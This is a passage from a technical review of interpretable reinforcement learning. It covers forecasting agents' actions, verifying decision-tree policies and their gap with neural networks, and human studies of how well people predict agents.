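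To test whether the agent follows this plan, Bush and colleagues changed the plan. They designed puzzles with a short and a long solution, and altered the network's activity so that the arrows followed the long one. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the mechanism in a network of the same general type. Particular parts of that network's memory store the direction in which the agent will push a box from each square. These directions form paths, which the network extends forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

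An observer can read the arrows as a forecast of the agent's whole run, although the agent was not built to provide one. The evidence comes mainly from one grid-based puzzle game, where a plan maps naturally onto the board.

### Simulating the agent in a learned world

Researchers can forecast the actions of an agent without a plan by running its policy in a world model, a learned imitation of the environment. Chung and colleagues let DRC and IMPALA act in such a model for five steps and gave the result to the predictor. The forecasts were more accurate than those based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans, because the model was almost identical to the real game.

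Chung and colleagues then made the model worse by giving it a much smaller network, cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions at random in the game, or displaying the agent up to one square from its true position. Forecasts of actions generally lost more accuracy when they came from simulation than when they came from plans. Chung and colleagues suggest that a planner can manage with roughly correct values, whereas a simulated agent that ends up in an unrealistic position may do things it would never do in the game. Neither approach was consistently better for the blue square. Some of the loss with cancelled actions was unavoidable, since no model could predict which actions would fail.

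Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a world model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition. High average accuracy therefore doesn't make a model safe to forecast with. On the lake, a model that omits a single hole would be right about nearly every move, but if the agent fell into that hole, the forecast would continue after the real run had ended.

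Dann and colleagues train models to reproduce the returns of policies instead of every detail of their trajectories. Such a model may leave out anything that doesn't affect reward, such as static on a television in the background. This is sensible for training an agent, but an observer may care about those details, such as the blue square. Chung and colleagues trained their world model to reproduce the whole picture so that it would include the square.

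Forecasts also depend on the runs used to train the model. *AnyGoal* (2026) explains that a model trained only on one agent's runs can learn to ignore the action it receives. If the agent always moves down from square 4, the model can predict what follows from the square alone. Its forecasts of that agent remain correct, but it may predict the same result for a move to the right. A fixed model can also become less accurate as the agent continues to learn. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a fixed model of a text-based science game predicted 81% of the game's responses exactly at first and 68% later, as the agent's behaviour changed. A model that trained alongside the agent stayed between 84% and 86%. It also predicted about three quarters of the steps that ended a run, compared with about half for the fixed model.

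### Decision trees that display their next ten actions

An agent can also learn to forecast its own actions. In *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026) train decision trees that output ten actions at every step. The agent carries out only the first, and the other nine are a forecast for the user. Training improves the first action in the usual way and rewards the others for matching what the agent later does.

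The forecast makes the tree larger. In a difficult version of the lunar lander, with strong wind, turbulence and random errors in the controls, the best trees with a forecast had about 573 parameters, while similar trees without one had 171. The trees with a forecast had an average return of 246, compared with 259 for those without and 273 for a neural network that also displayed its plans. A user would read the ten forecast actions but probably not the tree.

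Hirota and colleagues tested one tree by simulating its displayed actions with a model of the lander's physics to see whether they would lead to a crash. In 96 of 100 test runs, this produced a forecast of how the run would end:

| | Forecast: success | Forecast: crash |
|---|---|---|
| The lander succeeded | 50 | 29 |
| The lander crashed | 2 | 15 |

The forecast was right in 65 runs, or 68%. Always predicting success would have been right in 79 runs, or 82%. The forecast is therefore poor for general use, but it can still serve as an alarm. It predicted 15 of the 17 crashes, about seven steps ahead, and was right 96% of the time when it predicted success. However, about two thirds of its alarms were false.

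In another version, the agent's action is a weighted average of the actions its last ten plans contained for the current step, so it cannot easily abandon a plan. In the difficult landing task, trees trained this way from scratch scored 161, compared with 248 for ordinary trees. Hirota and colleagues had expected a lower score, because an agent in gusting wind has to react to events it could not foresee when it made its earlier plans. Trees that started from a copy of a trained network avoided this loss and scored 258.

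### How chance limits any forecast

Even a perfect simulator and full access to the policy leave some uncertainty. On slippery ice, the best possible Brier score for the lake agent's second action was 0.222. Measured by entropy, the agent's position after its first move has 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Two of the three possible squares lead to the same action, so its second action has only 0.92 bits. An agent's actions can therefore be easier to forecast than its position.

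The policy may also add randomness. If it chooses between two actions with equal probability, the choice adds one bit of entropy, even on firm ice. Chung and colleagues avoided this by making their agents always take the most probable action. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a policy with one fixed action per state can always achieve the lowest possible entropy rate, so an agent never needs to act randomly to be as predictable as possible.

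The chance that remains comes from the environment, but the agent can often influence how much of it there is by avoiding situations where outcomes are uncertain. Jarne Ornia and colleagues train agents to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R_t\Big] - k\,\bar h,$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\bar h$ is the entropy rate and $k$ sets the price of unpredictability. On a simulated motorway, raising $k$ from 0 to 1 lowered the estimated entropy rate from −0.88 to −1.51. (For continuous quantities such as speed, entropy can be negative.) The cars stopped overtaking and their average speed fell from 5.62 to 5.05. They earned less reward per step, but their runs lasted longer, so the total rose from 18.9 to 20.9.

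Predictability reduced reward more at a roundabout. The other traffic there was the main source of uncertainty, so the agents learned to drive through at a constant high speed, which few people would want from a car even if it made the car easier to forecast. One agent had an entropy rate of −2.13 and a total reward of 18.0, while a much less predictable agent, with an entropy rate of −0.23, earned 29.3.

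## Proving properties of the readable policy

A proof covers every state in a region, including those that agreement scores and forecast tests miss because they cover only sampled states. This matters most when failures are rare. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) used VIPER to extract a cart-pole tree that earned almost the maximum return. They then ran it from 100 million random starting states, and it failed within 200 steps from 12 of them. A test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding such a failure, and finding none would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below 0.3%.

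### A tree as a list of regions

Each leaf of a decision tree gives one action for a region of states. If every question tests a single measurement, the region is a box, with limits on each measurement. Suppose a lander observes its height in metres and its vertical speed in metres per second, with upward speeds positive. It can push itself up, push itself down or coast. A tree with four questions divides the states into five boxes:

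| Box | Height | Vertical speed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | at most 20 | at most −2 | push up |
| B | at most 20 | above −2, at most 1 | coast |
| C | at most 20 | above 1 | push down |
| D | above 20 | at most −10 | push up |
| E | above 20 | above −10 | push down |

An engineer wants to know whether the lander ever pushes itself down within 5 metres of the ground. These states also form a box, with heights from 0 to 5 and any speed. Only C and E have the action "push down". C overlaps the engineer's box, but E does not, because its heights start above 20. So the answer is yes, and any state in the overlap is an example, such as a height of 3 metres and an upward speed of 2.

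If the engineer asks only about a descending lander, C no longer overlaps the box either. Those two comparisons prove that the tree doesn't push down in any of infinitely many states.

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the general form of the query. For a policy $f$, a set of states $\mathcal{X}$ and a set of unwanted actions $\mathcal{Y}$, the policy violates the property if

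$$\exists x \in \mathcal{X}:\; f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}.$$

For a tree of boxes, this takes at most one comparison per leaf. For a neural network, the problem is NP-hard, and an exact method's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The query requires no model of the environment, but it does not show whether the lander can ever reach the counterexample or what would happen next.

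### The proofs for VIPER's trees

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to produce trees that are easy to verify. In 2018 they checked four properties:

| Property | Tree | Result | Assumption about the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong: small changes in the state do not change the action | 769 nodes | holds for changes of up to 0.5 to 2.8, depending on the state | none |
| Toy Pong: the ball never gets past the paddle | 31 nodes | false at first, true after a repair | no friction, perfect bounces, a minimum vertical ball speed |
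| Cart-pole: the pole stays up | 3 nodes | true for ten steps | a linear approximation of the motion |
| Cart-pole: the pole settles upright | 3 nodes, with a formula in each leaf | true if every measurement starts within 0.03 of zero | a polynomial approximation of the motion |

The check on Atari Pong shows how accurately a reader has to know the state. If every measurement is off by less than the calculated distance, the reader still predicts the tree's action correctly. The check took under three seconds for each of the five states tested. For comparison, the verification program Reluplex, run on a separately trained neural network, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

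In toy Pong, a wall replaces the opponent. To prove that the agent never loses, however long the game, Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies again from that point. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but a logic solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Adding one question to the tree fixed this, as did making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the agent never loses.

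The ten-step proof for cart-pole is much weaker. In the usual version of the task, ten steps last a fifth of a second. König and colleagues used VIPER to extract 21 new trees, with limits of 2 to 128 leaves. The three trees with the highest returns all passed a check over ten steps, but none of the 21 passed a check over 200 steps, and 20 of them failed in actual runs.

### Following a region through time

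To prove something about a whole run, a program has to combine the tree with equations for the environment. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety verification of decision-tree policies in continuous time*, give this tree for cart-pole, with angles in radians:

```
if pole angle <= −0.014:             push left
elif angular velocity <= −0.201:     push left
else:                                push right
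```

Suppose that all four measurements start between −0.05 and 0.05. The program cuts this box at an angle of −0.014. The tree pushes left in one piece and right in the other, and the second rule does not apply yet because no angular velocity in the box is low enough. The analysis then continues as follows:

1. Apply the environment's equations to each piece, using that piece's action.
2. Enclose each result in a new box or another simple shape.
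3. Check whether any of these shapes contains an unsafe state.
4. Cut the shapes at the tree's thresholds and return to step 1.

The new shapes can be slightly too large. A "safe" result is therefore a proof, while an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm.

Bastani and colleagues checked only the moments when the agent acts, so their method could miss a quadrotor that leaves its safety corridor between two decisions and returns before the second. Schilling and colleagues therefore also enclose all the states in between, which requires differential equations for the motion. They verified several distilled trees this way, some for unlimited time. Verification for unlimited time is possible when the analysis stops producing new states, because it has then covered everything that could happen later. They also prove that no algorithm can settle every case for unlimited time, even in a very simple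 environment.

König and colleagues use failed proofs to improve the tree. They trace each unsafe box back to earlier states and start half of the new training runs from these counterexamples. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps they could prove safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Extra training without the counterexamples reached at least 85.2, so the counterexamples account for only part of the gain. They could not prove any tree safe for all 200 steps, mainly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average return fell from 496 to 423.

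The results were better on a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions. In 53 of 60 attempts, König and colleagues obtained a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. Without the counterexamples, 46 attempts succeeded. Both sets of proofs assume that the equations are exact and that nothing happens by chance.

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* extends verification to larger readable policies that combine many trees. Researchers have also proved that a state machine that drives a car out of a parking space would not cause a collision during its first seven modes. When they allowed for larger errors in the equations of motion, they found a possible collision with the car in front. They then changed the distances at which the car reverses direction, and the proof succeeded.

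### Why the proof does not cover the network

If the tree is a surrogate, a property proved for it may not hold for the original policy. The lander's tree provably never pushes down while descending within 5 metres of the ground, but the network could still do so at 4 metres, even if the two policies agree in 99.9% of tested states. A single different action can also lead the network, over many steps, to states that the proof doesn't cover.

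In toy Pong, by contrast, the tree had a fault at the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues found that the original network did not share it, but they could not tell whether the network had other faults. A reader of the unrepaired tree would have forecast a loss that the network avoids. The proof showed that the repaired tree never loses, but the network remained unverified.

### Ways to close the gap

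The simplest solution is to let the tree choose the agent's actions, though the agent's return may be lower than with the network. Engineers can also keep the network and add a verified component that overrides unsafe actions, which König and colleagues describe as shielding. A reader can then rule out certain actions, but can't tell which permitted action the network will take.

The engineer can also prove where the tree and the network can differ, using the query from Marzari and colleagues on one leaf at a time. For box B, a network verifier checks whether the network does anything other than coast in any state in the box. If it never does, and the matching checks on the other four boxes also find no differences, the two policies are identical and every proof about the tree also holds for the network. If they might differ only in B, the engineer can repeat the safety analysis with all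 three actions allowed there, and a "safe" result will cover the network. The same idea works for continuous actions. If the network's force is always within 0.1 of the tree's, the analysis has to allow every force in that range.

Finding every state in which a network chooses an unwanted action can be slow. Marzari and colleagues compare methods for doing this. On a small benchmark called VCAS, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one found about 90% of those states in 0.3 seconds. On the lunar lander, three approximate methods found 75% to 77%. Approximate methods can find disagreements, but one that misses a quarter of them cannot show that there are none. The size of a region of states also does not show how often the agent visits it.

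When a verifier finds a state where the tree and the network disagree, engineers can add that state and the network's action to the training data, fit a new tree and check again. On firm ice, this check would find the error on square 1 of the frozen lake, a square DAgger never reaches. With continuous measurements, the search may never end, because a tree that tests one measurement at a time can only approximate a slanted boundary in steps. König and colleagues use a similar training loop that searches for unsafe states and trains on reward, so it does not make the tree a better copy of a network.

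For a single safety property, it may be better to verify the network directly. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, does this for environments with random outcomes. The proof then applies to the agent itself, but does not give readers a policy they can use to predict its other behaviour.

### Trees that match exactly

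If a controller is a finite table of states and actions, a tree with enough questions can reproduce it exactly, with every leaf giving the table's action. The program dtControl builds such trees. Schilling and colleagues point out that guarantees for the table then also hold for the tree. If the three-rule tree for the lake differs from the network only on square 1, adding one rule for that square makes the tree match the network exactly.

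Exact trees can be very large. One in the dtPaynt experiments had about 393,000 nodes. Azeem and colleagues, who extended exact trees to policies with memory, note that readers can ignore the lower levels of a tree to get a simpler picture. Removing those levels, however, makes the tree an approximation, and the guarantees no longer carry over automatically.

Some neural networks also have an exact tree. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, convert networks built from ReLU units, which output a weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

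1. For each unit, ask whether its sum is positive. Skip the question if only one answer is possible in that branch.
2. Once every unit is known to be on or off, each of the network's outputs is a simple weighted sum of the measurements. Ask which output is largest.
3. Put the corresponding action in the leaf.

In their example, the network has a single hidden unit and its choice depends on one measurement, $x$. The tree tests whether $x$ is above 0 and then whether it is above 0.001. It chooses action 3 if both are true and action 1 otherwise. The second test alone would be enough. An exact tree can therefore contain steps that reflect how the network calculates its action but don't help a reader. In trees for larger networks, each test may also combine all the measurements.

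Chang and colleagues converted all their test networks into trees in under a minute. Because each tree is equivalent to its network, they can verify the tree and let the network run the agent. This made verification up to 21 times faster on Mountain Car and up to twice as fast on cart-pole. Checking a whole run at once was still slow. For a Mountain Car tree with only three leaves, it took more than 60,000 seconds once the run was longer than 64 steps.

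### Where the methods stop

Exact conversion is practical only for small networks with few inputs. According to Chang and colleagues' formula, doubling the width of two hidden layers multiplies the tree's maximum size by 16 with two inputs, by 256 with four, and by about 10⁶⁰ with 100. Marzari and colleagues report that exact methods for mapping a network's unwanted actions also fail on larger networks, often because they run out of memory.

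Image inputs also make it hard to define the region that a proof should cover. "Height at most 5 metres" is easy to write as a box, but no simple set of limits on pixels describes every image of a lander near the ground. A proof can instead cover small changes to one image, but this leaves out most of the views the agent will encounter. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their Pong tree positions and speeds rather than images.

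Unknown environments limit proofs about whole runs. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their decision tree wins at Atari Pong because they had no equations for the game. For agents with memory, Marzari and colleagues note that a verifier must also determine which memory states can occur. If it includes impossible ones, it may report failures that could never happen.

A proof also covers only the property that someone chose to check. Bastani and colleagues' first cart-pole tree and the network it copied both earned the maximum return without being stable, because earning it requires keeping the pole above a certain height but not settling it upright. The tree that Marton and colleagues trained on a grid with lava would probably have passed a check that it never steps into lava, but by reading the tree they found that it ignored the goal.

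## Testing whether people can predict the agent

Marton and colleagues correctly predicted from a tree that their agent would fail when its goal moved. However, they had designed the training method and knew what to look for. To find out whether other people can predict an agent from a readable policy, researchers have to test them:

1. Show a participant the representation, such as a decision tree.
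2. Show a state, as a list of numbers, a picture or a short video.
3. Ask what the agent will do next.
4. Ask how confident the participant is, and record how long the answer takes.
5. Compare the answer with the agent's action.

Accuracy has to be compared with chance, because someone guessing between two actions is right half the time. Prediction time matters because a prediction that takes ten minutes is no use to a person supervising a moving car. People's confidence in each prediction shows whether they can tell their good predictions from their bad ones.

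### What the question asks for

Papers use this test for different tasks but often describe them all as predicting the agent. On the frozen lake, the three-rule tree gives "down" on square 1, but the network moves right.

- Tracing asks which action the displayed tree gives. On square 1, the correct answer is "down".
- Predicting the agent asks what the network will do. On square 1, the correct answer is "right".
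- Predicting in new states asks about states unlike those in which the participant has seen the agent. Someone who has watched it only on the top row might have to say what it does on square 14.

If the tree itself runs the agent, a person who traces the tree correctly has predicted the agent's action. Someone with the whole tree can look up a new state as easily as a familiar one, while someone who has seen only examples has to generalise from them. If the tree is a surrogate for the agent's policy, however, it may be less accurate on new states.

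Tracing accuracy and action agreement alone are not enough to calculate how well people predict the agent. Suppose readers trace a tree correctly in 90% of states, and the tree's action matches the network's in 78%. Readers could then correctly predict the network's action in anywhere from 68% to 88% of states, depending on which states they misread. If they misread the tree in a state where it disagrees with the network, they can predict the network's action correctly by luck.

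### Tracing a displayed policy

Silva and colleagues ran a tracing test with 15 participants, using policies for cart-pole. Each participant received a converted tree, a decision list (a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action) and a simplified neural network. For each format, participants worked out the policy's action in five states and then rated how interpretable and usable the format was.

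Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. The order of the three formats by time was also very consistent across participants. The published statistics give an agreement of 0.87, where 1 means that every participant's times put the formats in the same order. The comparison understated the network's difficulty, because Silva and colleagues had reduced its weights to two possible values and removed its activation functions to make the arithmetic manageable. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

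Silva and colleagues based their conclusions on ratings and times, not on how many answers were correct. The study therefore supports the claim that people find small trees quicker and more pleasant to use than networks, but it is much weaker evidence that people make fewer mistakes with small trees.

Qian and Zhao asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to work out actions from a Ms. Pac-Man tree in four trials. *ReShap* describes the same kind of test with 50 participants and four questions. Both papers present the task as a test of how well people can predict the agent's actions, but they score answers against the tree's actions, so even a perfect score would show only that people can trace the tree. The studies also had no group without the tree, so they don't support Qian and Zhao's conclusion that their method substantially improves human understanding.

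ReShap's questions also don't seem to belong to the tree that the paper describes. These are the comparisons along the path that each paper works through as an example:

| Step | Qian and Zhao's tree | ReShap's tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | feature 12 at most 14,173? | feature 13 at most 0.81? |
| 2 | feature 4 at most 2,305? | feature 7 at most 1.97? |
| 3 | feature 2 at most 6,695? | feature 11 at most 20.08? |

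ReShap's four questions give participants values only for features 2, 4 and 12, and most of the values are in the thousands. Nobody could use these values to get past the first step of ReShap's tree, which requires feature 13. The values fit Qian and Zhao's tree well. In the second question, for example, feature 12 is 6,893, feature 4 is 765 and feature 2 is 6,188, which leads to action 7 in that tree.

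ReShap presents the questions as based on its own tree, but they most likely come from the earlier one. If so, the 50 participants' answers are about a tree fitted to 36 selected states, and they are not evidence about the trees ReShap fits to all the recorded states.

### Trees, programs and text for the same driving policy

Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, ran a much larger study with 231 people recruited online. The agent was a car on a simulated three-lane motorway. Each participant received its policy in one of four formats:

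- a decision tree
- a program made of "if" and "else" statements
- a description in ordinary text
- a simplified version of the text with indentation

The tree was the car's actual policy, so surrogate error could not affect the answers. But participants had to judge the state themselves, because they saw videos rather than lists of numbers.

They first watched the car drive for a minute. They then saw four clips of eight seconds each and, after each clip, chose the car's next actions from five options and rated their confidence. Finally, they answered the same four questions again with the policy in front of them. Tambwekar and colleagues scored the change as

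$$\text{score} = \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{2n}\,\delta_{2n} - \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{1n}\,\delta_{1n},$$

where $c_{1n}$ and $c_{2n}$ are the confidence in question $n$ without and with the policy, from 0.2 to 1, and $\delta$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

This score mixes accuracy with confidence. A participant who corrects one wrong answer while keeping their confidence at 0.6 throughout gains 1.2 points. A participant who already had all four answers right and raises their confidence in each from 0.6 to 1 gains 1.6 points without predicting any better. The number of correct answers is easier to interpret.

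On that measure, participants with the tree did clearly better than those with text. They answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than participants with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than those with the ordinary text. On the score that includes confidence, participants with the tree scored 2.5 points higher than those with the simplified text, and participants with the program scored 1.4 points higher. These estimates all come from a regression that adjusts for participants' backgrounds, so they are not simple differences between group averages.

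Tambwekar and colleagues report that participants with little computer science experience scored better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. Some found the program discouraging, and one said it made them doubt their first answer. More experienced participants did relatively better with trees and programs and liked them more.

People's preferences were a poor guide to which format helped them. They rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program, although the tree led to more correct predictions. They also rated the program as harder to use than any other format. A company that chose the format its users liked best would probably have chosen one that led to less accurate predictions than the tree did.

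All participants saw the same clips twice, and all of them had a policy the second time. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice or from having longer to think. The formats can still be compared with each other, because every group had the same second chance, but the study cannot show how much any format helps compared with having no policy.

### Predicting from examples

People can also learn about an agent from examples of its behaviour, without seeing its policy. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) tested how well people could use such examples to predict what two agents would do in states the examples did not include. One agent chose treatments in an HIV simulator, using six measurements from a patient's blood. The other crossed a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour gave a different reward.

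Lage and colleagues chose the examples in two ways, each based on a different model of how people generalise. In the imitation learning model, a person copies the action from a similar example. In the inverse reinforcement learning model, a person works out what the agent is trying to achieve and plans how to achieve it. For each model, a computer selected the examples from which someone reasoning that way would best reconstruct the policy.

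Each of the 147 participants saw one set of 12 examples for the HIV task or 24 for the grid. After three practice questions, they predicted the agent's action in nine new states, with the examples still on the screen. The table gives the average accuracy, and the last column shows how well the computer did when its way of reasoning matched the way the examples had been chosen.

| Task | Examples for imitation | Examples for inferring goals | Chance | Computer |
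|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% | 67–78% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% | 78–100% |

Participants did better than chance but were wrong more often than right. On the HIV task, 78% of them described comparing the new patient with similar examples, which probably explains why the examples chosen for imitation worked better. On the grid, the choice of examples made no difference, but the way people reasoned apparently did. The 20 people who described working out the agent's goal were right 66% of the time, while the 11 who described copying similar examples were right 27% of the time. These groups were small, and participants had chosen their own approach, so the first group may just have been better at the task.

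The gap between people and the computer suggests that software tests alone may not reliably show how well people can predict an agent from a readable policy. The computer used the same examples as people but compared states by features that people did not always use. Some participants matched the shapes of the bar charts of blood measurements. Others thought the agent on the grid was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to the colours.

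Lage and colleagues did not give participants a tree or a program, and their tasks differ from the motorway task. Their percentages are therefore not evidence of whether readable policies work better than examples. Researchers would have to test both with the same agent to find out.

### Predicting from causal explanations

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) included a group that received no explanations. The agent played StarCraft II, and its explanations came from a graph of causes and effects in the game. For example, barracks allow the player to train soldiers, and soldiers destroy enemy units. When a participant asked why the agent had built a supply depot instead of barracks, the answer was that the agent had too few depots and needed more to destroy enemy units and buildings.

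The researchers drew the graph by hand, and a program learned the strength of each effect from the agent's experience. They divided 120 participants equally between four conditions:

| Condition | Average score out of 16 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 | 68% |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 | 63% |
| Explanations that name relevant variables | 8.97 | 56% |
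| Video only | 8.53 | 53% |

Participants watched five clips of the agent and, except in the last condition, asked questions about them. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The percentages come from a stricter scoring in which "I don't know" earned nothing.

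Participants predicted the agent significantly better with causal explanations than with video alone or with relevant variables. The detailed version, which added the agent's smaller actions to the graph, did not differ significantly from any other condition. Half of the test clips showed behaviour that a participant could explain with a single chain of causes from the training clips. The other half required combining several chains, and participants did slightly worse on these. The explanations had no significant effect on how much participants trusted the agent.

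This test is harder than tracing in that Madumal and colleagues' participants had to remember what they had learned, while Silva and colleagues' participants had the policy in front of them. A supervisor who has taken a training course would also have to rely on memory, unless they had a printed tree to consult.

A causal graph of the game also differs from a readable policy. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which builds on this work, points out that the graph shows why an action would be good, not why the agent chose it. Someone using the graph to predict a poorly trained agent could expect sensible moves that the agent never makes. The newer method therefore adds a surrogate decision tree with no more leaves than the agent has actions. In the StarCraft II task, this tree predicted 97% of the agent's actions. The explanations also name a later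 action that the current one makes possible, such as training marines now to attack later.

In the human study, 90 participants each worked through three scenarios, with a different kind of explanation in each:

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | With a later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying an enemy base | 38% | 50–53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

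(The paper gives two slightly different figures for one cell.) The new explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than the older causal explanations only in the last. That scenario asked participants what they would do next to help the agent. A correct answer shows that someone knows how to cooperate with the agent, which may be more useful than predicting it but is not the same thing. The study does not establish that adding the surrogate tree and the later action to the causal graph helps people predict the agent.

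*CausalXRL* (2026) also tests causal explanations against a control group, in a strategy game with workers, barracks and several types of soldier. In one question, participants choose which of eight plans the agent will follow when its enemy starts to build heavy units. The control group saw the current state of the game and could look back at earlier states. The other group had causal models of the current situation but could not look back. Because of this second difference, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the causal models. If looking back helps, the comparison understates how useful the models are.

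### Measuring simulatability without people

Studies like these are slow and expensive, and none could cover thousands of policies. Kohler and colleagues therefore rely on their two proxies, inference time (how long a computer takes to choose an action) and size in bytes. Before measuring either, they rewrite every policy as Python code with basic arithmetic, comparisons and "if" statements but no loops or specialised libraries.

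The rewriting makes the comparison fairer. Programmers normally write a neural network layer as one line that multiplies whole tables of numbers. That line is short, and highly optimised software runs it quickly, but a person following it would have to do every multiplication. The plain form writes out each multiplication, so all 64 in a layer with four inputs and 16 units add to the measured time and size.

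Kohler and colleagues found that no class of policy had the best balance of simulatability and return on every task. A tree might be best for one task and a linear rule or a small network for another. Some policies that were easier to simulate also had higher returns. Formal verification generally took longer for policies that were larger and slower to run, so these proxies for simulatability also give a rough idea of how hard a policy is to verify.

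They report that their proxies lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies. The times that Silva and colleagues recorded are consistent with this, since people were slower with a network than with a tree or a list. But these results only compare broad classes of policy. Nobody has shown that people make fewer mistakes with the better-scoring of two trees or two linear rules.

The proxies may go wrong on such finer comparisons for two reasons. First, a computer takes about as long to multiply two numbers as to compare them, while most people can compare 0.37 with 0.52 at a glance but need a calculator to multiply them. The proxies therefore probably make linear rules look easier for people than they are. Second, the proxies ignore what the inputs mean, so three comparisons involving features 12, 4 and 2 score as well as three involving height, speed and angle.

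Proxies calculated from the policy alone also cannot measure differences that come from how the policy is presented or who reads it. In the study by Tambwekar and colleagues, the tree, program and texts all expressed the same kind of policy, and a given tree and its program would become almost identical code in the plain form. Yet participants found the program much harder to use.

### A workable prediction study

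A study of whether a surrogate tree helps people predict a network would have to ask about the network and compare the tree with having no tree. The lunar lander would suit a first study, because its inputs are quantities that people understand. Researchers could assign participants at random to three groups:

- The control group watches clips of the agent and receives no representation of its policy.
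- The examples group watches the same clips and receives a page of example states with the network's actions.
- The tree group watches the same clips and receives the tree.

The examples group shows whether the tree is better than a simpler aid or whether any extra information would have helped as much. Otherwise, all groups should see the same states in the same form and have the same time limit. The study then runs as follows:

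1. Explain the task and the possible actions, and check with a short quiz that participants have understood them.
2. Show the clips, hand out each group's material and let everyone practise on three states.
3. Ask for the network's next action in 16 new states, with a confidence between 0% and 100%. Leave the material on the screen and record the time for each answer.
4. Pay a bonus for each correct answer, and give no feedback until the end.
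5. Afterwards, show the tree group the same states again and ask which action the tree gives.

The last step separates mistakes in reading the tree from mistakes in the surrogate. If a participant traces the tree correctly and predicts the same action for the network, a wrong prediction is due to the surrogate. A participant who traces the tree wrongly when it matches the network has made a reading mistake. When a participant gives different answers for the tree and the network, they did not simply follow the tree, perhaps because the clips suggested a different action.

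Researchers should take the states from episodes they did not use to build the tree, and give each participant a different selection. In ReShap's study, 50 people gave 200 answers about only four states, and adding participants would not have made those states more representative. Rare actions also need extra states. If the network fires a particular engine in 5% of states, a random sample of 16 states will include that action less than once on average. Researchers can select more of these states and report the accuracy for each action separately. They should do the same for states from unusual starting positions.

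The study needs fewer people if each person answers more questions. Suppose accuracy is about 50%, people's underlying ability has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two groups. They need about 47 people in each group if each person answers 16 questions, and about 121 if each answers four. The analysis should treat each participant's average as one observation, because answers from the same person are not independent.

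Two other scores help to interpret the results. One is the accuracy of always guessing the network's most common action, which participants should at least beat. The other is the accuracy of the tree itself when a computer applies it to the same states. If the control group is right 50% of the time, the tree group 65% and the tree itself 80%, the tree group has gained half of the improvement that the tree could have provided.

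Researchers could repeat the study with trees of different sizes. As the tree grows, people will make more mistakes reading it, and at some point those extra mistakes will outweigh the tree's better match with the network. Researchers cannot find that point by measuring agreement, inference time or size in bytes. The repeated study would also directly test Kohler and colleagues' proxies by showing whether people are slower and less accurate with the trees that score worse.

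## Deciding how much trust the predictions support

If a study finds that people with a surrogate tree correctly predict the network's action in 65% of states, someone still has to decide when to let the agent act and when to step in. Researchers studied the same decision for autopilots and factory controllers long before anyone distilled a network into a tree.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

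In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on. People can trust a controller but lack the time to switch it on, or rely on it mainly because they have little confidence in their own skill.

Trust is calibrated if it matches what the machine can do. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

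Suppose a delivery robot can get through 90 of a building's 100 doors without help. A questionnaire measures how much the operator reports trusting the robot, while the number of doors at which the operator leaves it alone measures reliance. An operator who steps in at ten doors relies on the robot at 90% of the doors, which equals its success rate, but this reliance is calibrated only if those are the ten doors where the robot would fail.

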